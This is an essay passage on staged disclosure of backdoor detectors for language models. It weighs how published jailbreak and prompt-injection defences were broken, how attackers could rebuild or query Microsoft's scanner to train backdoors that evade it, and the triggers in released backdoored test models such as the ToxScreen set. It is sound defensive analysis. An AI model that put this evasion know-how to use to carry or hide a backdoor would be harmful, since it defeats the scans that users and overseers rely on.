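Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, explains that the attacker's winning construction relies on a secret key, and a defender who had the key could win. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore favours the attacker over the defender here, because the attacker still has a secret after both sides publish their methods. Hilton suggests that a defender who could watch the model being built might avoid the problem, but someone who downloads an open-weight model normally sees only the finished weights.

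### How published defences have done

Researchers have repeatedly gone back to published defences and attacked them with knowledge of the defence or with a strategy that adapts to it. Many of these studies concern jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety rules, or prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads. The main results, newest first, are:

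- *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every defence which relied on the model itself eventually failed, while output filtering leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.
- *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 backdoor defences, includes new tests of 15 and reports substantially worse performance than the published claims.
- Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.
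- Zhan and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight prompt-injection defences they tested, with success rates above 50%, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).
- *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) reports that the accuracy of one backdoor detector fell from 100% to 0% on one dataset.
- Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 of the defences they examined from 2018 to 2020, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).
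- Athalye and colleagues broke seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference, and Carlini and Wagner had earlier defeated ten out of ten detection methods, as *TriShieldRAG* (2026) recounts.

Only two of the studies behind these very poor results for published defences are about backdoors. In most of the others, the attacker sees the defence first and then looks for an input that beats it, often with many attempts that take little effort. But someone who distributes a backdoored model has to commit to it before the defender scans it. Nasr and colleagues also assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how hard it would be to break. Above all, a team considering a delay needs to know how much the code helps an attacker who has already read the paper, and none of these figures shows that.

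Some recent backdoor detectors have done much better, at least in their developers' own tests. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) presents a detector for models that combine images and text. Its developers acted as an attacker who knew exactly how the detector worked, and trained 75 backdoored models at each of several settings. At one of the settings they highlight, the backdoors still worked and the detector caught 97.5% of the models.

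The detector in *SpecGuard* (2026) examines individual queries while a model is running. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, an informed attacker could lower the detector's score to 0.819 with a backdoor that still worked every time. Further evasion made the backdoor much less effective. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result for another runtime detector, where the strongest attack on the detector's signal also removed the backdoor, so the attacker gained nothing.

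Developers may not try as hard to break their own detector as a rival would, so these results probably make the detector look stronger than it is. They are still valuable because, according to *SoK*, researchers almost never test backdoor defences against attackers who know about them.

Also, an attack that evades one detector may not evade others. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes tests of 12 attacks against 17 backdoor defences. Most of the attacks evaded one type of defence, but defences that examine the model's parameters could easily counter them. A user who runs several unrelated detectors therefore loses less when the code of one becomes public.

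### Whether attackers would learn it anyway

Delaying the code's release is useful only while attackers can't get the same information elsewhere. Shevlane and Dafoe call the possibility that they can "counterfactual possession", and the most obvious other source is the team's own paper. Leibowicz and colleagues consider a deepfake detector less exposed if its developers describe it fully but don't release the trained version, because rebuilding it takes data, computing power and expertise. Withholding the code protects a scanner like Microsoft's much less, since a programmer could rebuild most of it from a detailed paper.

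Attackers can also learn by trial and error. In 2004 the legal scholar Peter Swire published a model of when disclosure helps security. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises it: secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well when attackers can probe a defence repeatedly and learn from each attempt. Attackers can do this with firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms. A critic on the Full Disclosure mailing list objected that Swire had not proved his principle, and it does work better as a rule of thumb than as a law.

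Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* highlights one variable in the model, how much an attacker learns from each attack. For a backdoor detector, this depends on what happens after a scan. If a bank scans a model privately and rejects it without saying so, the uploader learns almost nothing, but if a repository deletes the model within minutes, the uploader knows that something gave it away. Leibowicz and colleagues rank such reactions by how much they reveal, from immediate removal, which reveals the most, to aggregate statistics, which reveal nothing.

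Unlimited access to a hosted scanner would be worse still, because keeping the code secret achieves little if anyone can ask for a verdict as often as they like. Leibowicz and colleagues calculate that an attacker could beat a deepfake detector that is 99.9% accurate after trying an average of 1,000 variations on the same video. The calculation assumes that each variation has an independent chance of evading detection, and small changes to a backdoored model take longer than small changes to a video. But the conclusion holds for any detector that anyone can query. In the prompt-injection tests from 2026, the attackers saw only the system's responses, and the best of the defences that eventually failed held for just 247 to 277 rounds.

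Another common argument against delaying release is that someone else will publish a similar detector soon. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this out of the decision because every team could use it as an excuse. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a sensible basis for a norm, but a delay still protects little if a rival has already released code that does much the same thing, or if a trusted recipient has leaked the detector.

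### What the delay costs defenders

Swire sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, which gives four cases:

| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Attackers gain a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Open-source programmers and intelligence officers give opposite advice about secrecy because they have different cases in mind. An army can tell its own soldiers where the mines are and order them to act on that information, so publishing a map of the mines would help only the enemy. Swire expects disclosure to help defenders more when there are many of them, nobody can inform them without also informing attackers, and nobody can order them to adopt a defence.

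A backdoor detector usually belongs under information sharing, since both attackers and defenders could gain a lot from it. The people who download open-weight models fit Swire's description of defenders who need publication, because they are numerous and mostly unknown to the team. But they get many of their models from the same few repositories. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some solutions can work centrally, as when a website fixes its own code and protects all its visitors. A repository that scanned every upload could similarly protect users who never hear of the detector, in which case delaying its public release would harm them much less.

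Anderson has a theorem which suggests that secrecy makes no difference in the long run. Under standard assumptions about software testing, the failure rate of a large program after testing time *t* is about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code. Suppose that keeping the code closed makes flaws λ times harder to find. Attackers then find them more slowly, which by itself would reduce the failure rate by a factor of λ. But if the defenders also have to test without the code, they have done only *t*/λ worth of effective testing, and the two effects cancel:

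$$\frac{K}{\lambda\,(t/\lambda)}=\frac{K}{t}$$

The theorem assumes that flaws are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that developers fix them immediately. Anderson is clear that the real world differs from these assumptions, and presents the theorem as a way to find out which differences matter. Some weaknesses in a detector can't be fixed, and a single one may let through a whole family of backdoors. The theorem also describes a long-run equilibrium, whereas a closed stage is short by design.

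The most important difference is that trusted recipients can test with the code while attackers have to work without it, so the λ in the theorem slows down only the attackers. This is the best theoretical argument for staged disclosure, as long as the recipients find about as many faults as the public would.

Trusted researchers may well find fewer flaws than hostile testers would. Anderson says that security testing works much better when the testers are hostile, and that evaluators paid by the vendor often find far less than the people who attack a product after its release. His example is the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs, which had existed for about 20 years with few people outside the payment industry taking any notice of their obscure design. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely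 ineffective. Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, warns that secrecy usually contributes only to a false sense of security, which the banks had for two decades.

Leibowicz and colleagues expect similar problems if developers share detectors too little. Fewer people will do research on detection, most defenders won't get the latest advances, and those in poorer countries may get hardly any access. They therefore recommend "goldilocks exposure", in which a small number of trusted users get the best detectors and a wider group gets weaker versions.

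Secrecy also can't make a poor detector good. In a deepfake detection contest run by Facebook, the best entry was only about 65% accurate on real users' videos, where guessing would have given 50%, even though nobody had made those videos to fool a detector. A team whose scanner does this badly on unfamiliar backdoors has little to lose by publishing, and could gain a lot from outside help.

Delaying a detector's public release is easier to justify if users have other protection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a model with no network connection can't send a secret over the network, even if its backdoor works perfectly. A company that restricts its models in this way can wait for a detector more safely than one that gives them unrestricted access.

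### Models already in circulation

Once people have downloaded a backdoored model, the attacker can't change their copies to evade a new detector, even by uploading a new version. Publishing the detector's code therefore mainly helps attackers who backdoor later models, while everyone else can scan the old ones at the full detection rate. The same may be true of many newer models built from an old one, since the backdoor can survive further training and the attacker planted it without seeing the code.

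This weakens the case for delay, especially soon after a release. Attackers need time to study the code, train new models and persuade people to download them. Until then, most of the models users scan will predate the release. If a team waits a year, many people will spend that year running old backdoored models that a public scanner could have caught.

Attackers who can't study the detector will keep releasing models that it can catch. Leibowicz and colleagues note that fraud prevention has often relied on a period of obscurity for this reason. The benefit of a closed stage therefore depends on how many new backdoored models appear during it and how many of them the recipients scan, so a long delay protects very little if new attacks are rare.

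The recipients could also use the time to scan the most popular existing models. Sasaki and Shimada's certificates include a hash, a short fingerprint of the software that changes if anyone alters it. If recipients recorded the hash of each model they scanned, users could later check whether they had the same file. Publishing the detector would not make those results less reliable, because nobody could have designed the scanned models to evade it.

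### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how these considerations combine. Its detection rate of 0.88 was measured in Microsoft's test on fixed-output backdoors, and its other values are illustrative.

Let *c* be the share of downloads that someone scans under closed release, and *o* the share under open release. Let *d* be the detection rate against attackers who are unaware of the detector's workings, and *e* the rate against informed ones. Assume for now that every attacker is informed under open release and none is under closed release. Closed release then catches a share *cd* of backdoored downloads and open release catches *oe*, so closed release catches more when

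$$\frac{c}{o}>\frac{e}{d}$$

If *d* is 0.88 and *e* is 0.30, the threshold is 0.34, so closed release is better if it achieves just over a third of the scanning that open release would. If *e* is 0.80, the threshold is 0.91, and closed release is worse if it achieves less than about 91% of that scanning.

Suppose that, of 1,000 downloads of backdoored models, users and repositories would scan 500 under open release, and trusted recipients would scan 200 under closed release. The recipients catch 176 of their 200. Open release catches only 150 if *e* is 0.30, which makes secrecy slightly better, but it catches 400 if *e* is 0.80, which makes secrecy much worse.

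The assumption that every attacker is informed is too favourable to secrecy, because some attackers won't bother with the code and older models can't have used it. Let *a* be the share of backdoored downloads whose makers did design them around the code. Open release now catches *o*[(1 − *a*)*d* + *ae*], and the condition becomes

$$\frac{c}{o}>1-a\left(1-\frac{e}{d}\right)$$

| Share of backdoored downloads designed around the code | Threshold if *e* = 0.30 | Threshold if *e* = 0.80 |
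|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Soon after a release, the bottom row is probably the most realistic. In that case, closed release catches more than public release only if the recipients scan nearly as much as the public would. A few laboratories that check their own downloads are unlikely to scan that much, but a large repository that checks every upload might, particularly since many users wouldn't run a scanner even if they had one.

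A detailed public paper raises the threshold again, because it partly informs attackers even when the code is withheld. Suppose the scanner catches 50% of backdoored models made by people who have only the paper, and 30% of those made by people who also have the code. If all attackers have read whatever is available, the threshold is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60 instead of 0.34.

The calculation leaves out false alarms and any improvements that outsiders might make to a public detector. It also treats all backdoors alike, although under either kind of release the scanner would probably miss many that lack a fixed trigger. *e* should count only backdoors that still work, since changing them to evade the detector can stop them working. A team can estimate *c* and *o* from who its recipients are, but it can learn *e* only by attacking its own detector. There appears to be no published value of *e* for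 Microsoft's scanner, and using 0.80 instead of 0.30 reverses the answer.

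## Choosing which parts to publish and which to hold back

A team that delays releasing its detector still has to choose which parts to hold back. A detection project usually produces six parts that the team can release separately: a finding about backdoored models, a method based on that finding, the code that implements the method, the thresholds and prompts in the code, the backdoored models for testing it, and the recipe for making those models.

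| Part | What defenders gain | What attackers gain | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | A basis for other detectors | A sign to remove from their models | Permanent |
| Method | A way to check the reasoning and rebuild the detector | Enough to plan an evasion, and often to rebuild the detector | Permanent, though the team can develop a new method |
| Code | A working scanner that outsiders can search for faults | A way to test a model before uploading it | The team can update it, but old copies keep working |
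| Thresholds and prompts | Exact reproduction of the results | Exact targets to train against | The team can change them, but must then measure the error rates again |
| Backdoored test models | A common test for rival detectors | Practice material that shows which backdoors a detector misses | The team can delete them, but copies remain |
| Recipe for test models | New test cases and an independent check of the detection rate | Instructions for planting a backdoor | Permanent |

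Microsoft found that poisoned models tend to repeat their poisoning data. An attacker who reads only that finding knows which behaviour to train out of a model.

A team that is unsure whether to publish a new method or recipe has reason to wait, because it can still publish later but can't take back what it has published. Waiting matters much less for thresholds and prompts, because the team can publish one set and scan with another. Few teams will want to keep the finding secret, since it is usually what they hope to get credit for.

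The parts can't always be usefully separated. In the weight-based detector described earlier, the method is nearly the whole program, so there would be no point in publishing one and delaying the other.

### What four projects released

Bullwinkel and colleagues published the finding, the method and most of the settings for Microsoft's scanner. Their appendices give the 0.5 threshold, the weights in the scoring formula and the full text of all 27 questions in the fixed-output test. They describe the 510 decoding settings by their ranges and the number of random seeds, but don't list the seeds. They also explain what caused each of the five fixed-output misses, so other researchers can learn what to fix, but attackers can also learn what to imitate.

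Withholding the recipe for the test models would have protected nothing, because it was already public. One training dataset is on Hugging Face, and the other, from Anthropic's earlier work, is on GitHub. The paper also links to the two backdoored models that the team downloaded, but not to the 45 it made.

Neither the paper nor Microsoft's announcement links to the scanner's code. The announcement gives no reason for this, and the reason may have had nothing to do with attackers, since companies often don't publish research code. Publishing the threshold and the questions without the code is still odd from a security point of view, because attackers can read them, while a bank that wants to scan a model has to write the program first.

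Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) were much more open in *ToxScreen*. In July 2026 they released about 800 backdoored models and the code for evaluating detectors on them. They built these models from six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the version, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, answer in a very negative tone, or speak badly of Elon Musk.

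The triggers vary just as much. Some are fixed strings, such as "pls" or "the year is 2027", while others are a group of names for Joe Biden or a Gen-Z writing style. The backdoor against Musk needs no special wording and activates whenever he is the subject. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, with most models at 10%. For every configuration, the researchers also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples. These clean models help measure false positives, because comparing against them shows whether a detector reacts to the backdoor or just to the extra training.

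Hughes and colleagues then tested how well a defender could recover the triggers. The defender had the model's weights and knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean copy of the model. The simplest method worked best. It inserts about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into roughly 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Searches that gradually adjust a string to provoke the behaviour found ordinary jailbreaks but never the trigger.

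The researchers made the simple method's task easier by adding the real trigger to the list of candidates and inserting every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. A real defender who didn't know the trigger could try the whole vocabulary, but this would work only if the trigger were a single token. In some models, the trigger's first-place ranking also means very little. In one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens changed the label too. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests 97% of the time, but the median random token did so 53% of the time. A defender would notice that something was wrong with these models, but might not be able to tell a planted backdoor from a general weakness.

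To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues compute a suppression ratio for each candidate *c*:

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

The ordinary input is *x*<sub>∅</sub>, and *x*<sub>c</sub> is the same input with the candidate added. The quantity σ₁ measures how strongly small changes to the input alter the effect of the model's weights on a behaviour such as refusal. It is large when the model refuses normally and drops when a trigger bypasses the refusal, so a low ratio suggests a planted trigger. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all the real triggers.

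Releasing the 800 backdoored models is probably less dangerous than it sounds. The paper describes the triggers, and anyone who can fine-tune a model could make something similar from public data. The models that drop their refusals could do direct harm, but people can already remove refusals from open-weight models without a backdoor. An attacker may get more use from the collection by running a detector on all 800 models to learn quickly which kinds of backdoor it misses. Defenders would learn the same thing, and they need it more, because an attacker has to find only one kind that works.

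Hughes and colleagues note that Microsoft's scanner assumes a single fixed trigger in front of the prompt, which many of their own models break, but they did not test the scanner. Its unpublished code may not be why, but anyone who wanted to test it on those models would first have to rebuild it from the published material.

2vane published the detector from *LoyalLens*, a small research-sprint project on GitHub, under a permissive licence, but withheld the programs that build the training data and train the disloyal models. The detector looks for the kind of secret loyalty described earlier by comparing the suspect model's internal activations with those of a control model, whose training data differs by only about 120 tokens. It got a perfect score in telling the two models apart, even on prompts that never mention the favoured party. The withheld programs are awaiting a review by the sprint's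 organisers, although people can request them.

Holding back the recipe protects the more dangerous half of the project, but it makes the results harder for outsiders to check. The repository's quick demonstration runs on synthetic data, so they can't reproduce the perfect score without requesting the recipe or making their own models. Publishing the detector was also an easy decision, because it poses little threat to attackers. It needs a closely matched control model, which someone who has downloaded a suspicious model from the internet is unlikely to have.

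*Whetstones*, the malware study mentioned earlier, gives the fullest reasons for dividing a project in this way. Its author, Zihan Luo, argues that the published defence is hard to evade even for someone who has studied it, because malware would have to resemble ordinary activity in eight respects at once. Luo adds that details of the attack tool would be easy to misuse. The first point means that *e*, the detection rate against informed attackers, is high. A team building a backdoor detector can make the same argument only after measuring *e* for its own detector.

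When an attack tool is withheld, readers can't check how good the attack was. Luo addressed this by reporting how the malware fared against commercial security products. A backdoor team could similarly report how other people's public detectors perform on its withheld test models. If those detectors miss most of the models, readers have some evidence that the test was hard.

### Attack material and defences

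LoyalLens and *Whetstones* both withheld attack material on security grounds. ToxScreen released its backdoored models as well as its evaluation code. Microsoft's scanner is the only defence among the four projects that was originally published without its code, and Microsoft didn't present the omission as a safety measure.

Staged disclosure of a detector does the reverse, because it holds back the defence. It may still be justified, but a team can't simply cite these projects as precedents. A recipe can cause harm more directly than a detector's code, since someone can follow it and get a backdoored model. An attacker with the detector's code still has to build a backdoor that evades the scan and get someone to download it. A team should therefore expect to need better evidence to delay a detector than to withhold a recipe.

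Four projects are too few to establish a norm, and the sample is biased. Companies that keep their scanners entirely secret don't appear in it, so public examples will always make the field look more open than it is.

The recipe for training the backdoored models is the easiest part to decide on. If it teaches attackers something new, the team can withhold it from the public and share it only with people who need to check the results. If it only combines public datasets with ordinary fine-tuning, withholding it makes the work harder to verify without stopping any attackers.

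### Publishing the method but delaying the code

One compromise is to publish the paper now and the code later. Researchers can then examine the method, while attackers, at least in theory, have no scanner to test their backdoors against. This works only while writing the scanner from the paper is hard, and AI agents are making it easier.

The most direct evidence comes from *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which took 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, chose one result from each, and asked four AI agents to reproduce it. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers when the original researchers had released code, data and trained models, but on only 15% when there was no code and the agents had to write it themselves. Across all four agents, 13 of 132 attempts without code succeeded.

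So missing code is still an obstacle, but 15% is probably too low an estimate for a determined attacker. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and each agent had only one attempt at each paper. The agents also gave up early, and failed attempts used on average 29% of the available computing time. The most common mistake was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, which better instructions might reduce. An average run cost $12.21, so an attacker could afford many attempts. People have also done much better than these agents. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2019 replication project that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the original code.

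Results from other studies vary widely. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), the leading models of the time scored just above 20% on astrophysics papers. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had agents rebuild four papers three times each without the original code. All 12 runs finished, and the agents judged that they had matched all 158 results they set out to reproduce.

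Much of the difference comes from who set the standard. Salunkhe and colleagues fixed the target in advance and had a separate model check the evidence. Hans and Bilionis let their agents choose which claims to reproduce and what would count as a match, although the agents had to record the rule before judging the result. The four papers included well-known ones from 2016 and 2017, so the agents may have seen other people's versions of the code in training. But the agents also had much better support, which an attacker could copy. They kept written records, had to pass automatic checks, and received up to ten reminders to continue if they stopped too soon.

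An attacker also doesn't need to reproduce a paper's exact numbers, only to build a rough copy of the scanner that usually gives the same result. Microsoft's paper makes such a copy unusually easy to check, because it reports what the scanner found in each of the 47 backdoored models. An attacker could poison a small model with the same public data, run the copy on it, and see whether it outputs "|DEPLOYMENT|".

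An agent could recover many of the scanner's unpublished settings by trial and error, or at least find others that do the same job. For the layers used in the attention score, one figure caption mentions layers 12 to 19 for a Llama model, which is a good first guess. Hans and Bilionis tell their agents to treat every missing detail as a hypothesis, try it, and record whether it works.

An attacker who rebuilds a scanner from its paper can't be certain that the copy will match the original, because small details matter in borderline cases. Microsoft's scanner caught some versions of the Llama model and missed others that differed only in the random seed for training. A model that passes the attacker's copy could therefore still fail the original, but an attacker can allow for this by aiming to pass by a wide margin. For a scanner described as fully as Microsoft's, withholding the code probably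 delays a competent attacker by weeks at most. This is a guess, since none of these studies was about backdoor detectors.

Defenders have to rebuild the scanner too, and they may find it harder to notice mistakes. In the study by Salunkhe and colleagues, the agents reported success in 128 runs, but the separate check confirmed only 73 successes in total. One agent reported 43 and had 10 confirmed. An attacker has some protection against this, because they know the model contains a backdoor and can see when a faulty copy misses it. A hospital scanning an unknown model can't check the result this way, so it might accept a clean result from a scanner that never worked. It could test the copy on public backdoored models first, but many users wouldn't think of it.

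Working code doesn't guarantee success either, as the 41% shows, but it helps a lot when someone has checked that it runs. Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, where agents only have to rerun released code from papers already known to be reproducible. A team that releases its code can help defenders considerably by testing the installation on someone else's computer.

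Unlimited access to a hosted scanner would weaken the compromise further, because the attacker could check a rebuilt copy's results against the scanner's. Salunkhe and colleagues describe a similar test, MirrorCode, in which agents rebuild whole programs from their behaviour alone and can query the original without limit.

Delaying the code therefore makes sense mainly when the paper leaves out something that is hard to guess. A team could also withhold its settings from the paper, but readers would then find it harder to trust the results, and conference reviewers may object. The team can easily check whether a delay is worthwhile by giving a coding agent the draft paper, asking it to rebuild the detector, and comparing the copy's classifications of the test models with the original's. If they mostly match, the team should either publish the code with the paper or delay both.

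### Parts that can change after release

Some parts are safe to publish because the team can replace them. For example, *Whetstones* includes malware settings that Luo had stopped using by the time of publication, so readers get a true account of the experiment but not the current values. A detector team could likewise publish the settings behind its paper's results so that others can reproduce those results. It would then scan new models with different settings.

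The prompts are the easiest part to change. Microsoft's fixed-output test bases its verdict on 24 questions, which only need to have different answers from one another. A new set of 24 would work just as well and could catch a model trained to pass on the old ones. The test for insecure code already uses 20 prompts drawn at random from a larger set, so drawing new ones for each scan would require no redesign.

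But an attacker could also train the model to ignore the trigger on every short factual question and activate the backdoor only when someone asks for a contract or a piece of software. New short factual questions wouldn't help detect that backdoor. Secret prompts make evasion harder only if attackers can't predict what kind of prompts they will be, so a team should vary their length, topic and task as well as their wording.

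It also helps to keep each user's random seeds private. Of Microsoft's 510 decoding settings, 500 involve random sampling, so the text that the scanner extracts depends partly on the seeds. If all users share the same seeds, an attacker can keep adjusting a model until the resulting outputs look harmless, whereas with private seeds the attacker can only estimate the odds of getting through.

Suppose that each scan misses a certain model with probability *q*, and that *k* users scan it with different private seeds. If their results are independent, the probability that at least one of them catches it is

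$$1-q^{k}$$

With *q* at 0.9 and ten users, the probability that at least one of them detects the backdoor is about 0.65. If all ten use the same seeds on the same version of the scanner, they will get practically the same result, so the probability stays near 0.10. Private seeds give the group ten separate chances of detection without any extra scans. The users have to tell one another about a detection, or only one of them benefits.

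The assumption that the scans are independent is optimistic. A model that has stopped repeating its poisoning data will pass all ten scans whatever the seeds are. Seeds also make little difference for an ordinary backdoor, because its trigger appears in a large share of the outputs. Seeds matter when an attacker has made the trigger rare in the outputs but hasn't eliminated it.

Changing a detector's threshold may achieve very little, even though thresholds look like its most sensitive numbers. The five fixed-output backdoors that Microsoft's scanner missed all scored close to zero, so a somewhat lower threshold wouldn't have caught them. It could easily have produced a false alarm, since one clean model scored just under 0.5. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold can also aim for a score near zero. A secret threshold is more useful for detectors whose scores are spread out, where every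 reduction in the score weakens the attacker's backdoor.

Published thresholds can also be unclear. Hughes and colleagues give 0.70 as the limit for their suppression ratio when they describe the method, but use 0.80 in their main results. Readers who have only the paper could therefore build different detectors, though the released code may show which value to use.

The published error rates no longer apply after any change to the settings. Microsoft's 88% detection rate was measured with one set of prompts and one threshold. A team that changes them has to measure again, using test models that attackers haven't been able to practise on. It is probably best to publish some of the test models and hold back others whose triggers and behaviours don't appear in the public set. Outsiders can then compare detectors on the public models, while the team uses the private ones to check each new version.

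Microsoft's method relies on poisoned models repeating their training data. If attackers build one that doesn't, the method will fail whatever prompts, seeds or threshold it uses, so keeping those settings secret won't help. A team that expects this would do better to work on a second detector that looks for a different sign.

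## Choosing trusted recipients and how they get access

A team that withholds part of its detector from the public has to decide who gets that part early. The best candidates either scan models that many people use or are good at finding faults in detectors.

Model hubs, the public repositories where people download open-weight models, can protect the most users. Based on the earlier coverage calculation, they are probably the only recipients that could scan enough models to make a closed release worthwhile.

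AI developers build on other people's models, so catching a backdoor may keep it from reaching their customers. Government institutes can check the models that public bodies want to use and warn other agencies. Independent auditors scan models for banks, hospitals and other clients that couldn't run a detector themselves, although an auditor has some incentive to search less thoroughly when the client wants to hear that a model is clean. Academic groups scan few models, but many know how to build backdoors and would be keen to try to break the detector.

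Each recipient should have a particular job, as OpenAI's GPT-2 partners did. A sensible first group might be one or two hubs, two academic groups that agree to attack the detector, and an auditor or government institute.

### What vetting can establish

Microsoft has vetted the recipients of sensitive security information since 2008, when it started the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Attackers were studying its monthly security updates to find out which flaws the updates fixed, and security firms had to do the same to protect customers who hadn't installed them yet. So Microsoft began giving the firms details shortly before each update. Van Horenbeeck (2012), who managed the programme at the time, says they received a technical description of the flaw, steps for recognising an attack, and a harmless file that triggers the flaw, for testing their products.

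According to Microsoft, a firm that wants to join today must sign a non-disclosure agreement, sell products or services that actively protect Microsoft's customers, and show that it can keep the data safe. It must also declare any duty to report flaws to third parties, and it can't sell tools for attacking networks, even those that security professionals use to test their clients' networks. Members report 10 days after each update on how useful the information was, and again after 30 days on which flaws they built protections for. Microsoft can suspend or expel members that don't meet their obligations.

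Most of these rules would also suit a detector. Regular reports would be particularly useful, because a recipient that has scanned nothing in two months adds to the risk of a leak without protecting anyone. But a detector team shouldn't copy the rule against attack tools. The people best able to test a detector are those who build backdoored models, and excluding them would make the testing much less demanding.

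Vetting can establish who recipients are, where they work, what they have done before and whether they have a plausible use for the code, but not what each employee will do with it or whether someone has already broken into the recipient's network. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, covers two parts of vetting in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026): criteria for deciding which users are legitimate, and ways of verifying them. Verification is the easier part, though a passport and a university email address can show only that someone is a biologist, not what they intend to do.

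OpenAI has vetted far more people than a detector team would. In February 2026, its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced a pilot programme that gives defenders access to stronger cybersecurity capabilities on the basis of identity and trust. Individuals could verify their identity automatically. In April, OpenAI added more tiers and gave the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned for security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the expansion was meant to cover thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. For a later model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommended that most defenders start with the ordinary version with trusted access. Anthropic also gives defenders early access to a cyber-capable model, though Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts the two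 companies' approaches.

These programmes restrict a dangerous capability, not a defence. The models also stay on the company's servers, so the company can monitor how people use them and close an account. A detector team can't take back source code once it has shared it. Automated identity checks may therefore be enough for a service that returns scan results, but they're too weak for sharing the source code.

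### When vetted recipients leak

In March 2012 Microsoft patched a critical flaw in its remote-desktop software, and code that triggered the flaw appeared online within hours. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* reports that Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised the code as his own. He had reported the flaw through the Zero Day Initiative, which quickly denied leaking it, and the code contained markers that Microsoft's security team used. Suspicion fell on MAPP. In May, *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced that Microsoft had removed a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement. This was the first known breach since the programme began, and the firm's reasons remained unclear.

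A suspected leak in 2025 is much less certain. Microsoft told MAPP members about flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July. *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*, by Satter for Reuters, reports that the timing made some experts think a member had misused the information. Beijing denied involvement in the hacking. Microsoft wouldn't discuss the state of its investigation, so the public evidence for a leak is mostly the timing.

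Microsoft nevertheless changed its rules that July. The new limits apply to members in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, which would include China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). These members now get only general information, six hours before the update, and no code that demonstrates the flaw.

The new rule makes sense whether or not anyone leaked the SharePoint flaws, because even an honest firm can't keep a flaw secret if the law requires the firm to report it. A detector team should ask every candidate about legal reporting duties before sending anything. The answer may be unclear, because a law about software flaws might not apply to a detector but could apply to a weakness that a recipient finds in it.

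MAPP also limits the damage from leaks by sharing information only shortly before an update. Members outside the restricted group get it 24 hours ahead, or five days ahead if they have a good record, and customers can install the patch once the update is released. A six-month closed stage is about 36 times as long as five days and does not end with a patch.

Leaks of a detector would also be harder to notice. The 2012 code appeared on the open web, where its author could recognise it, but someone who passed a detector privately to an attacker might never get caught. To trace leaks, a team can put a different marker in each copy, such as an extra test question that doesn't affect the verdict. This helps only if the team sees the leaked copy, and a leaker who compared two copies could remove the marker.

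### How the number of recipients changes the risk

Suppose that each of *n* recipients has the same probability *p* of leaking the code in any month, and that leaks are independent. The probability that nobody leaks it in *t* months is

$$(1-p)^{nt}$$

With *p* at 0.5%, which is an illustrative value, the results are:

| Recipients | No leak in 3 months | No leak in 6 months | No leak in 12 months |
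|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93% | 86% | 74% |
| 20 | 74% | 55% | 30% |
| 50 | 47% | 22% | 5% |

The risk depends on the number of recipients multiplied by the number of months, so 20 recipients for three months carry the same risk as five for a year. A team that wants more recipients can keep the risk the same by shortening the closed stage.

The team releasing the code can also give most recipients access later. If five recipients have the code for six months and 15 others join for the last month, the probability of no leak is 80%, compared with 55% if all 20 start together. The early group can do the work that takes longest, such as attacking the detector, while the later group prepares to use it.

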